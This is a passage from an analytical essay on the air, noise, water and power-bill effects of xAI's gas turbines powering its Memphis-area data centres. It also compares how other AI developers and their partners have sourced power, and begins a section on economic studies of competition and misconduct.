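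The NOx estimates rose mainly because the plant grew. The first works out at 3.4 tons a year per megawatt of capacity, and the two for 59 turbines at 3.1 and 3.8, so xAI's own data roughly match its critics' calculations. Estimates of carbon monoxide differ far more. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* cites a Reuters figure of 4,000 tons for 30 turbines, nearly seven times what the NAACP calculated for 27.

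WPLN News says the 59 turbines produce more NOx than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas. It compares them with Cumberland, Tennessee's largest coal plant, which emits 3,921 tons a year. But Cumberland's figure comes from federal emissions data, while the turbines' figure assumes they run at full output. To match Cumberland, they would have to average about 89% of full output on the lower estimate, or 74% on the higher one. They could, but a plant with spare turbines might not run them that much. Even at half output, they would release at least 2,200 tons a year, which is a lot for an area that already has too much ozone.

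### What satellites and monitors found

The neighbourhoods nearest Colossus 1 have no permanent air monitors, so researchers had to find other ways to see whether the air had changed.

For TIME magazine, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases, from before and after June 2024. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reports that average levels rose 3% after an adjustment for weather, and that peak levels rose 79% immediately around the data centre and 9% in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood a few miles away.

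Sun argued that peaks matter more than averages because high concentrations do more damage. But the 79% compares the highest hourly reading before xAI arrived with the highest one afterwards, and one unusual hour can change a maximum a lot. Fu and Sun also thought the changes probably reflected both xAI and heavier use of the nearby Allen gas power plant. Their results are consistent with pollution from the turbines but can't show how much there was.

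*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, by Jia, Titu and Batbaatar of the University of Memphis, reports much less cause for concern. They used a computer model recommended by the EPA to calculate how the exhaust would spread over Boxtown and over Riverview, a pollution hot spot nearly seven miles away. PM2.5, already above the national limit, would rise by about 1%, while nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide would stay well below their limits. The team also compared satellite data on PM2.5 from before and after the data centre began operating on 1 September 2024, and found no significant change.

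The two satellite studies don't contradict each other, because one looked at nitrogen dioxide and the other at fine particles. One weakness of the Memphis model is that its emission figures came from xAI. Hardiman reports in *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* that Chunrong Jia modelled the 15 turbines in the company's permit application, when more than 30 were on the site. xAI had promised good pollution controls on those 15, so the model probably described a cleaner plant than the one running that spring. Jia, who did the work unpaid at the request of the mayor's office, spoke of "huge uncertainty".

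The city commissioned its own tests. According to De Chant (2025), in TechCrunch's *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions*, a contractor sampled the air in Boxtown, Whitehaven and downtown Memphis on 13 and 16 June 2025, and the city said that none of the ten pollutants tested had reached a dangerous level. The Southern Environmental Law Center called the analysis "flawed" because it left out ozone, the Memphis Flyer reports. Some air quality experts told Chow that the contractor had placed monitors underneath buildings, possibly against EPA guidance, and had sampled for only two 12-hour periods.

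Two days of sampling can rule out a constant, severe hazard from the gases tested, but it is weak evidence about other days, when the wind may blow from another direction or more turbines may be running. Jia and colleagues say a laboratory's two-day monitoring campaign in June 2025 confirmed their model. That was probably the city's campaign, in which case both reassuring results depend on the same measurements.

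The plant in Southaven is much larger, and there is even less data on it. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, put up three air monitors at her home. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found PM2.5 above EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time, Scientific American reports. The monitors couldn't show how much of the PM2.5 came from the turbines.

No published study seems to have compared hospital visits before and after the turbines arrived. Memphis has the country's second-highest rate of emergency visits for asthma, according to the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA, 2025). That makes residents more vulnerable to any added pollution, but the city's asthma problem predates xAI. Chow interviewed a Boxtown woman who in July 2025 had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years, and a local doctor who suspects that the turbines are making his patients worse.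 The turbines may be to blame, but individual cases can't establish that in a city with so much asthma and so many other polluters.

### How researchers put a price on exhaust

Because the health effects are hard to observe directly, researchers estimate them in steps. Harvard researcher Michael Cork describes the process in *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, published by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He first estimates how much pollution leaves the plant, which is difficult because outsiders often don't know how many hours it runs. He then uses a dispersion model to calculate where the pollution goes. Some of the NOx turns into fine particles (PM2.5) on the way, so the plant can raise PM2.5 levels many miles downwind. Finally, he uses earlier health studies to estimate the illness and deaths caused by the extra exposure, and puts a dollar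 value on them.

A small rise in air pollution can do tens of millions of dollars of damage a year if it reaches enough people. In an invented example, a plant raises average PM2.5 by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre for a million people, of whom 10,000 would die in an ordinary year. If each extra microgram raises the death rate by 0.6%, the plant causes three more deaths a year. Cork estimated that a gas-powered data centre in Virginia would cause 3.4 to 6.5 deaths and $53–99 million in damage a year, or about $15 million per death, including the damage from illness. At that rate, the invented plant does $45 million in damage a year. Most of that is the value economists assign to a lower risk of dying, and only a small part is hospital bills.

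Cork's company, EmPower Analytics Group, also produced the best-known estimate for Southaven, $30–44 million a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the NAACP against xAI, commissioned the study and announced the estimate in *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026), the day before a public hearing on the plant. The figure covers the 41 permanent turbines that xAI was then asking to build, though news reports sometimes attach it to the unpermitted ones.

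At the Virginia rate, the Southaven figure implies about two or three deaths a year across the region. PM2.5 would rise by 0.5 micrograms in some neighbourhoods. The study compares the added risk to each resident there with the average American's yearly risk of dying in a drink-driving crash.

The estimated damage depends heavily on how much the plant runs. In *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*, Cork and Dominici (2026) assumed that the Virginia site would emit the maximum its permit allowed. If they did the same for Southaven, the $30–44 million estimate is for a plant running at its legal limit with its promised controls working, and actual damage would be lower in a year of lighter use.

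xAI's proposed permit allowed nearly 20 tons of fine particles (PM2.5) a year from the 41 permanent turbines, while the NAACP's complaint gives 180 tons for 27 temporary ones with less than half the capacity. Catalysts reduce NOx but don't filter out particles, so better controls can't explain most of that gap. One of the figures is probably badly wrong. If the permit's figure is too low, the study may understate the harm from the permanent plant. If the complaint's is too high, the temporary turbines did less damage than the NAACP suggests.

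If the estimate is right, damage of $30–44 million a year is about $82,000–121,000 a day, close to the maximum fine for a single violation. A 1,240 MW plant would support $12–15 billion a year in revenue at the lower SemiAnalysis rate, so xAI could compensate everyone harmed for well under 1% of that revenue. This supports the view that the data centres are worth having. It also limits what can be inferred about AI safety, because a company might accept the ordinary harm from a power plant but be unwilling to risk a disaster with a model. But xAI doesn't pay for the damage, so it has no financial reason to compare the damage with the price of a catalyst.

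The harm also falls unevenly. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) looked at who lives near the plant. According to Tom's Hardware, 94% of the people in the affected area on the Tennessee side are Black, compared with 52% in the rest of the county. On the Mississippi side, the figures are 46% and 33%.

### Noise, water and power bills

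Noise is the easiest harm to trace to xAI, because neighbours can hear where it comes from. *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (Eggers, 2026) describes Jason Haley, who can see a wall of the site from his back garden in Southaven. He said the sound never stops, and that he sleeps badly and no longer enjoys being outdoors. An acoustics firm's report from March 2026, cited by Scientific American, found that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb. That is a difference of about 20 to 40 decibels, since people hear each rise of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling in loudness.

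xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but low-frequency sound goes over walls and through closed windows, as WPLN News explains. Haley, Logsdon and another neighbour sued in June 2026. The Memphis Flyer reports their allegation that the turbines run continuously although their makers designed them for power cuts and short tests. Southaven's mayor told NBC News that the permanent turbines would be quieter. If so, some of the noise is a cost of haste. The rest comes from putting a power plant beside houses, which a permit for air pollution wouldn't have prevented.

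In Memphis, xAI promised to build an $80 million plant to recycle waste water for cooling. The steelmaker Nucor and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company, agreed to use the recycled water too, which would have reduced demand on the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. A local water campaigner called the plan a "huge step in the right direction". xAI then paused construction with the plant partly built.

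The same campaigner later told the city council that finishing the water plant would cost another $100 million. That is less than three days of what Anthropic pays xAI's parent company for computing capacity, which is $1.25 billion a month. Memphis had no binding agreement to enforce, and its utility's chief executive said he learned of the pause when everyone else did. SpaceXAI says work could restart in early 2027. xAI could have finished the plant without switching off any chips, so the pause looks more like a choice about where to put money and engineers than a consequence of the power shortage. It also shows the risk of relying on voluntary commitments, since xAI met its own deadlines for computing but let a promise to the city slip.

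The effect on household power bills is harder to establish. Earthjustice, which campaigns and sues over data centre projects, argues in *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* that data centres raise bills when utilities build power plants for them, charge them a discounted rate and recover the difference from other customers. Bills could instead fall where a large new customer pays its full share of the grid's fixed costs. Colossus 1 takes about 300 MW from TVA, so Memphis customers face some of this risk.

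xAI built its own power plant in Southaven, and in March 2026 it signed a voluntary White House pledge under which AI firms supply or pay for the power their data centres need. A data centre that makes its own electricity spares other customers the cost of new power stations, but if it burns gas on site, the neighbours breathe the exhaust. Politicians who want to protect household bills may therefore be encouraging more plants like the one in Southaven.

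### What the area gets in return

Chow reports an estimate that the first data centre would bring Memphis $25 million or more a year in property tax. xAI didn't ask for the tax break that the city often gives to industry. Memphis has since set aside a quarter of the property tax from xAI's sites, up to $100 million, for projects within five miles of two of them. Southaven's mayor expects the city's share of the new revenue to reach nearly a quarter of its main operating budget in 2028. xAI has also agreed to pay for renovations at four schools.

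These are large sums for places that have struggled to attract investment. The tax revenue forecasts come from supporters of the project, but they don't have to be exactly right for the gain to exceed $30–44 million a year in health damage. But different people get the revenue and the health damage. Southaven and its county collect the tax on the power plant, while the law centre's list of the places with the largest increases in PM2.5 includes Whitehaven and Westwood, across the state line in Tennessee. Spending the revenue on things like a new school roof also does little for people whose asthma gets worse.

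### What waiting would have avoided

xAI's permanent plant gives a fair idea of what a slower route would have produced, because it is about the same size as the temporary one in mid-2026. Oil and Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) gives its capacity and permitted emissions. All the figures below are yearly maximums, and the last two rows divide them by capacity.

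| | 59 temporary turbines | 41 permanent turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,400 MW | 1,240 MW |
| Main air pollutants | 4,400–5,300 tons, NOx alone | just over 1,300 tons, all together |
| Greenhouse gases | 7–8 million tons | just over 6 million tons |
| Main air pollutants per MW | 3.1–3.8 tons, NOx alone | about 1 ton, all together |
| Greenhouse gases per MW | 5,000–5,700 tons | about 4,800 tons |

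At the permanent plant's rate, 1,400 MW of turbines would emit about 1,500 tons a year of all the main pollutants combined, so at least 2,900 of the 4,400 tons of NOx, or about two-thirds, are due to haste. These are yearly rates for the full fleet, which took nearly a year to assemble, so actual emissions in the first 12 months were much lower.

The permanent plant may not be as clean as its permit suggests. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) argues that Mississippi relied on modelling by xAI that understated pollution from the plant and nearby sources. According to the Memphis Flyer, the state regulator replied at the public hearing that the plant could meet every air quality standard if it complied with its permit.

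Waiting would have helped the climate much less. The permanent turbines emit nearly as much greenhouse gas per megawatt as the temporary ones, so most of the climate harm comes from running such a large data centre on gas. A combined-cycle plant would use about a third less fuel, but xAI would have had to wait years for its turbines.

Building fast also deprived neighbours of a say. Krystal Polk, whose house faces the Southaven plant, told Scientific American that TVA had visited several times before it built a gas plant nearby, but that xAI never visited. In February 2026, when 27 turbines were already on the site, Representative Steve Cohen of Memphis wrote to xAI asking for an inventory of them, their emissions data and an explanation of the pollution controls it had chosen (Cohen, 2026). A permit application would have made much of this information public before construction began.

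Whether xAI was careful depends as much on when the harm was assessed as on how large it was. Its turbines in Memphis had been running for about six months when Jia released the first modelling of their effect, in March 2025. The draft permit for Southaven then left the 27 temporary turbines out of its emissions estimates, as the NAACP complained in its comments to the state. The damage may turn out to be modest, but nothing public suggests that xAI checked before it switched the turbines on. An AI developer that released an untested model would also have been careless, even if the model turned out to do little harm.

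## Do other AI developers make the same choices?

xAI switched on dozens of turbines before any regulator had reviewed what they would do to the air. If rivals facing the same shortage of power did likewise, competition explains its conduct better than the habits of its managers do. Most of those rivals have turned to gas too, but lawful pollution isn't corner-cutting, so what matters is how each firm went about it.

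### Many plans and few running plants

Several groups have counted the gas plants that developers want to build for data centres, and most of them have a reason to prefer a high count. Thomas runs Cleanview, which sells its full report for $4,900. The Environmental Integrity Project, which published the count by Bird and colleagues, campaigns against such plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) also comes from an advocacy group. BloombergNEF is a useful check because it is an energy research firm and doesn't campaign. Its figures appear in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) and, five months later, in Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026).

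| Count | Date | Announced | Running | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Mid-2026 | 90 GW at 59 data centres | 2 GW | About 1.1 GW |
| Bird and colleagues | April 2026 | 143 GW at 74 plants | Not counted | Four plants |
| BloombergNEF | March 2026 | 114 GW in 115 projects worldwide | 2 GW | 7.5 GW |
| BloombergNEF | August 2026 | 126 GW at 99 US plants | – | – |
| Better Data Center Project | October 2026 | 177 GW | – | – |

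The independent totals are about as large as the others, so the campaigners don't seem to have inflated the plans. But Thomas classes 60% of the 90 gigawatts as announcements or early-stage proposals, and Bird and colleagues found that half the projects on their list had not applied for an air permit. More than a third of the plants in BloombergNEF's August count would be in Texas, where the governor has since paused approvals of data centres.

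The counts differ most on construction. BloombergNEF relied on permits, news reports and company announcements, while Thomas also checked satellite photographs, which may explain part of the gap. For example, Fermi America describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports no noticeable work there for months, because Fermi had no tenant and couldn't raise the money without one. Bird and colleagues had interpreted a photograph released by Fermi in February as a sign that the project was going ahead.

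Thomas and BloombergNEF agree that only about 2 gigawatts of this capacity is running. Thomas found it at four data centres. Two are xAI's, with 1,498 megawatts between them, which leaves only two others for comparison. Most other developers have no plant yet, so they have had no chance to run one without a permit. But rented turbines can arrive in weeks, and few developers seem to have used them as xAI did. The comparison should improve soon, since Thomas expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027.

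Vantage, a data centre company, owns one of the other running sites. Its utility in Virginia said a grid connection would take many years, so Vantage brought in eight gas turbines and has run the site on them since September 2025. The turbines operate at all hours, a few hundred feet from some homes, and residents compare the noise to jet engines. The nuisance is much the same as the one xAI's neighbours live with, but Vantage's plant has an air permit. Cork and Dominici used the permit's limits in their health study.

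Ketan Joshi, a climate writer who used to work in the wind industry, rejects the idea that xAI is unusual. *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* (Joshi, 2026) cites a database of 1,358 data centre projects, of which 184 would emit more greenhouse gas than Colossus 1 and more than 800 would emit more fine particles. He concludes that "most apples are bad apples". But his figures include planned projects, and he accepts that many of them may never go ahead. Like Masley's list, they also measure harm rather than skipped precautions.

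### OpenAI and Oracle

OpenAI works through partners such as Oracle and the property developer Related Digital, so their conduct is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's own managers. At the Abilene site in Texas, the partners planned ten gas turbines with a capacity of 361 MW, according to a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that a reader quoted beneath Thomas's earlier count. If those turbines have catalysts that work as well as Bird and colleagues assume for new plants, they could emit about 126 tons of NOx a year at full output, half the usual threshold for a major source. The 27 turbines at Southaven had just over a third more capacity, and the NAACP put their potential emissions at 1,700 tons. A developer in a hurry can therefore use small turbines and pollute far less than Southaven allegedly did, provided it pays for the controls.

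Related Digital wanted to build a 1.4-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community of 2,277 people. The township refused to rezone the farmland in September 2025. Two days later, according to Gadget Review, Related Digital sued for "exclusionary zoning", arguing that Michigan law doesn't let a community completely exclude an essential kind of development.

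The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reports that the board voted 4–1 to settle after a two-hour closed meeting. Planet Detroit (2025) lists the main payments in the settlement, which both sides filed in court on 15 October: $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. These total about 0.2% of the project's $7 billion cost.

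Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, then tried to join the case. She alleged that the township had broken the state's Open Meetings Act by settling without a public vote, but a judge refused to let her join, Planet Detroit reports. In January 2026 the board rezoned the land because it thought the court had ordered it to, then reversed itself after its lawyer advised that no court can order a rezoning. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reports that the reversal did not affect the project, which could go ahead under the settlement.

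Related Digital was entitled to sue, and the township would be responsible for any breach of the open-meetings law. Michigan Public's *Saline residents protest data center project* (2025) reports that the local utility, DTE, is due to supply the electricity, so the site doesn't depend on a private gas plant. Residents still lost a decision that they thought was theirs, within weeks of making it. That loss matters, but Related Digital imposed it by going to court, whereas xAI went ahead before any court or permit authority had considered its plant.

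New Mexico is a better test because the state obstructed a project there. Oracle is the tenant of Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus that will also serve OpenAI. In March 2026, and again in July, the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the company Energy Transfer run part of the site's gas pipeline across state land (Schulz (2026), in *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). She cited low revenue for the state and environmental concerns, according to D’Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*. She also said the pipeline would benefit the project's investors and do nothing for state land (KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026)).

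The air permit also ran into trouble, even after the applicant had switched from turbines to much cleaner fuel cells. Environmental groups complained of a lack of due process, and the state's Supreme Court paused the proposed air permit and a permit for a water well (Brown, *New Mexico pressed pause*, 2026). In mid-September the court rejected two challenges and let the permitting resume (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026). By then builders had already started on the data centre, which EPA's 2025 guidance allows if they put up only the shell.

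By October, the pipeline's expected completion had slipped from August 2026 to February 2027, and Oracle was considering trucking in gas at four times the price. It has already done this for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Trucking in gas makes sense only if time is very valuable. At full output, 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells would burn roughly 380,000 million Btu a day. With pipeline gas at $4 per million Btu, the fuel would cost about $1.5 million a day, and trucking would add about $4.6 million a day. The same capacity would earn $67–81 million a day at the lower SemiAnalysis estimate, so Oracle could comfortably afford the trucking. Oracle is as obviously in a hurry as xAI, but it has tried to save time by spending money, and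 its partners changed the equipment when the turbine permit ran into difficulty.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Meta is building on-site gas generation in New Albany, Ohio, where its project and one by the data centre company EdgeConneX will together add 736 MW. Bird and colleagues list a 336 MW EdgeConneX plant there, which would leave about 400 MW for Meta. Meta's large new campus in Louisiana needs billions of dollars of new power infrastructure from the utility Entergy. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Entergy had promised other customers wouldn't pay for it, but its officials have since backed away from that promise. If households do end up paying, they will bear an external cost of the project, though the utility and its regulators will have decided how to divide it.

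Nebius, a Microsoft partner, is in a position close to xAI's. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion deal to supply Microsoft with computing from New Jersey in nine instalments. Seven of them depend on a 400 MW on-site gas plant starting up in 2026, and Nebius has struggled to get the plant's air permit. If the instalments are equal, about $13.5 billion depends on the plant, which gives Nebius a strong reason not to wait for the permit. Thomas nevertheless lists the project among those that permitting has delayed.

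Chevron is also building a gas plant for Microsoft in West Texas. About 30 miles away, Amazon will burn gas at an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County. Outsiders learned that Amazon was the developer only when Cleanview identified it in August 2026. Day and Chediak report that the two plants could generate more than 10 gigawatts and emit up to 45 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, nearly half as much as all of Washington state, where both companies are based. All of this would be lawful with the right permits.

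Amazon and Microsoft used to compete to look green, and both say their climate goals haven't changed. Amazon is considering solar power and batteries for the Pecos County site. But Drew Wilkinson, who once organised Microsoft employees to demand tougher climate policies, says the companies that set the standard for corporate climate action are now building fossil-fuel plants "at a breakneck pace". Because these are rich, established firms with reputations to protect, their change of course is some of the best evidence that the pressure to secure electricity extends well beyond xAI.

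Thomas names Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as having on-site power projects, but not Google. However, a 2026 Fortune headline reports that Google was told to halt work on data centres in Finland after it cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before an environmental review was finished. Whether Google broke Finnish law depends on what the rules allowed at that stage. If they required it to wait, this would be the closest parallel to xAI's conduct at any of its large rivals, because both companies went ahead before the check was complete.

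### How Anthropic and Google came to rent from xAI

By the spring of 2026, xAI had moved the training of its Grok models from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk gave this as his reason for being willing to rent out the older site. According to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), Bloomberg found a different reason, which was that the company had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the links between Colossus 1 and its other data centres.

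Anthropic had more customers than it could serve and had been rationing access to its Claude models. Its revenue was running at over $30 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. It raised its customers' usage limits the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the deal was meant to raise those limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

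Two weeks later, xAI's parent company SpaceX disclosed in its stock market filing that the agreements also covered Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (filing quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Scientific American puts the total number of chips at about 325,000, which suggests around 100,000 are at Colossus 2.

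*Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (Wittenberg, 2026) discusses the lease in light of xAI's record at Colossus 1, as most of Anthropic's critics have done. But by then xAI had removed most of the unpermitted turbines there and had a permit for the rest. Colossus 2 was still in dispute, because it drew power from the Southaven turbines, over which the NAACP had sued the month before. When Anthropic extended the deal to Colossus 2, it agreed to use computers that depended on those turbines while a court was considering whether the turbines were legal.

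Google followed in June, agreeing to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029 (Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026)). Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet higher-than-expected demand for its business software. It also owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025 (The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026)). The published terms don't specify the site, but xAI told the court in October that its Southaven facilities support Google's Gemini as well as Anthropic's Claude.

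### What a tenant is responsible for

Neither tenant chose the turbines, and if Anthropic had turned Colossus 1 down, another company might have run the same chips on the same power. If so, the lease added little or no pollution.

Rent pays for more building, which weakens this defence. SpaceX built the first parts of Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual cost, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That can't include the chips, because Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 work out at $38 million per megawatt with them. One month of Anthropic's rent would therefore pay for about 460 MW of new capacity, excluding chips. The temporary fleet at Southaven grew by half in the two months after the lease. xAI was expanding anyway, so we can't tell how much of that growth was due to the rent, but customers were rewarding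 xAI for having capacity ready sooner than anyone else.

Colossus 1 was available to Anthropic within weeks, sooner than the capacity from its other large deals. Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and capacity from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027. xAI had saved perhaps two to seven months at Southaven by not waiting for a permit, and a tenant could now benefit from some of that saved time by renting capacity, without breaking any rule itself. Competition can therefore let firms benefit from corner-cutting they would never do themselves.

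Anthropic was paying enough that it could also have made its payments depend on permits or catalysts, and the 90-day clause lets it leave if xAI refuses. It may have asked for this in private. In public, it said that it was "very intentional" about where it added capacity and listed democratic government, suitable laws and secure supply chains as its criteria, but it did not mention air pollution. It said that it needed the capacity to serve subscribers and did not mention safety research, which makes this particular deal hard to defend by arguing that a careful company must stay at the frontier.

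Climate Insiders reports that Enduring Planet and Daniel Gershenson publicly cancelled their Anthropic service over the lease. Such losses were probably too small to change the company's mind, given the revenue that the new capacity could support.

Anthropic has since started buying generators itself. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators that a Texas supplier, OnePWR, had ordered from Caterpillar about two years earlier, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic first meant to buy only the power, then took over the orders. The generators' capacity is nearly as much as the 1.775 gigawatts that xAI had at Southaven by July 2026, according to Scientific American. Nobody outside the deal knows where the generators will go, so it is too early to say whether Anthropic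 will wait for its permits.

Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power at the sites where Anthropic has contracted for computing, mostly from the less efficient kinds of turbine and engine. It also calculates that gas and coal will supply 98% of Anthropic's power in 2028. The 98% figure is based on the assumption that any new demand on the grid makes fossil plants run harder, which is reasonable in the short term but would make almost any large new data centre look just as bad. The group's stronger finding is that Anthropic has announced no contract for renewable power in the United States, only in Norway and Canada.

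### Permits, cleaner machines and promises

The permit figures suggest that most developers apply for permits before they start building. In Thomas's count, 36% of the announced capacity has permits but isn't yet under construction, about 30 times the capacity being built. Bird and colleagues found four plants under construction in April 2026, all with final permits. However, their list includes xAI's permanent plant at Southaven but not the temporary one beside it, so it would also miss temporary plants built by other developers.

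Having a permit also doesn't prove that a developer met the spirit of the rules. In West Virginia, Fundamental Data plans a power plant of over 1.6 gigawatts and proposes to limit the plant's operating hours so that its emissions stay below the major-source threshold. The state approved the permit, its Air Quality Board upheld it, and local groups are appealing. Fundamental Data hopes to house AI developers' computers but isn't an AI developer itself. It is relying on a disputed reading of the rules, as xAI did, but it applied for its permit before building anything.

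Some developers have chosen cleaner equipment. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, now has 14% of the equipment orders that Thomas tracks, largely because of Project Jupiter. Caterpillar's engines and turbines account for 33%. David Pomerantz, who runs a group that monitors utilities and favours renewable energy, told Day and Chediak that companies under pressure to get power fast are "sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty". Fuel cells also save time, so choosing them may be weak evidence that a firm cares about pollution.

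Several firms have also promised to protect other people from higher power bills. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which xAI signed in March 2026, asks AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" their power and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Bird and colleagues cite experts who doubt that it will have much effect on prices.

Anthropic also committed to cover any increase in consumer electricity prices that its American data centres cause. This goes further than paying for its own supply, but someone would have to separate Anthropic's share of a rise from the effects of fuel prices, storms and other data centres. Entergy's retreat in Louisiana shows how easily such an assurance can weaken once the bills arrive. A utility regulator could make Anthropic's promise binding by writing it into the terms on which the company buys power. The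 Saline settlement is more modest than either promise, but a court can enforce it.

### Did more pressure mean worse conduct?

The table sorts what each firm, or a partner building for it, is known to have done. The label "lawful" is correct only if the developer gets any permits it still needs.

| Firm | Conduct | Kind of conduct | Signs of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Ran turbines before it had permits in Memphis and Southaven | Disputed reading, which a judge has rejected at Southaven | Fitted catalysts to some turbines |
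| OpenAI and Oracle | On-site gas at Abilene; partner sued Saline Township; fast building in New Mexico | Lawful external cost | Fuel cells in place of turbines; pays or may pay extra for trucked gas |
| Meta | On-site gas in Ohio; heavy demand on Louisiana's grid | Lawful external cost | None reported |
| Microsoft | Gas plant in Texas; partner's gas plant in New Jersey | Lawful external cost | Partner delayed while seeking a permit |
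| Amazon | Very large gas-powered site in Texas | Lawful external cost | Considering solar and batteries |
| Google | Cleared trees in Finland before a review was finished; rents from SpaceX | Possible rule-breaking in Finland; external cost accepted as a tenant | None reported |
| Anthropic | Rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2; bought 1.7 GW of gas generators | External cost accepted as a tenant, including from disputed turbines | Promised to cover increases in power prices |

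Nearly all these firms have turned to gas power, including those that once promoted their climate goals the most, but only one firm in the table is known to have run a large power plant without a permit. The record supports the claim that the whole industry has become more willing to burden other people in lawful ways, but one firm went well beyond that, so it would be wrong to conclude that "everybody does it".

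Pressure explains some of the differences between companies. xAI started late and did the most to save time. Anthropic was rationing its service when it took the Colossus lease. But Google also rented from SpaceX, even though it has been building data centres since 1999. Nebius and Oracle had billions of dollars depending on a permit or a pipeline, and they appear to have accepted the delay or paid to shorten it. If pressure alone decided which companies departed from usual practice, at least one of them should have acted more like xAI.

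The officials that developers dealt with may matter as much as the developers' own choices. Regulators in Memphis and Mississippi told xAI that it could run its turbines without a permit, while New Mexico blocked a pipeline twice and New Jersey made Nebius wait. Oracle may have been patient partly because it had no choice. Developers can also choose their regulators by choosing where to build, and five states account for 83% of the on-site capacity that Thomas counted. Fundamental Data's Casey Chapman told three senators that the company's West Virginia site avoided "the local zoning, permitting, and regulatory layers that add cost and time".

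No large AI developer is known to have applied for a permit after its regulator offered it the exemption that xAI received. Doing so would be much better evidence of restraint than waiting for a permit because the regulator required it.

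## What other industries show about competition and about misconduct that spreads

Only a few AI developers have had the chance to run a power plant without a permit, and only one is known to have done so. That is too few cases to show whether competition makes firms cut corners, or whether a firm that breaks one kind of rule is likely to break others. Economists have studied both questions in older industries, where thousands of firms work under the same rules and some have many more rivals than others.

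### Garages that pass cars they should fail

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and the garage may also lose repair work worth over $2,000 a year.

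*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, done at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The estimate rose to 0.09 points after the study allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. The first rival raised the pass rate about three times as much as the average rival did, and the rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

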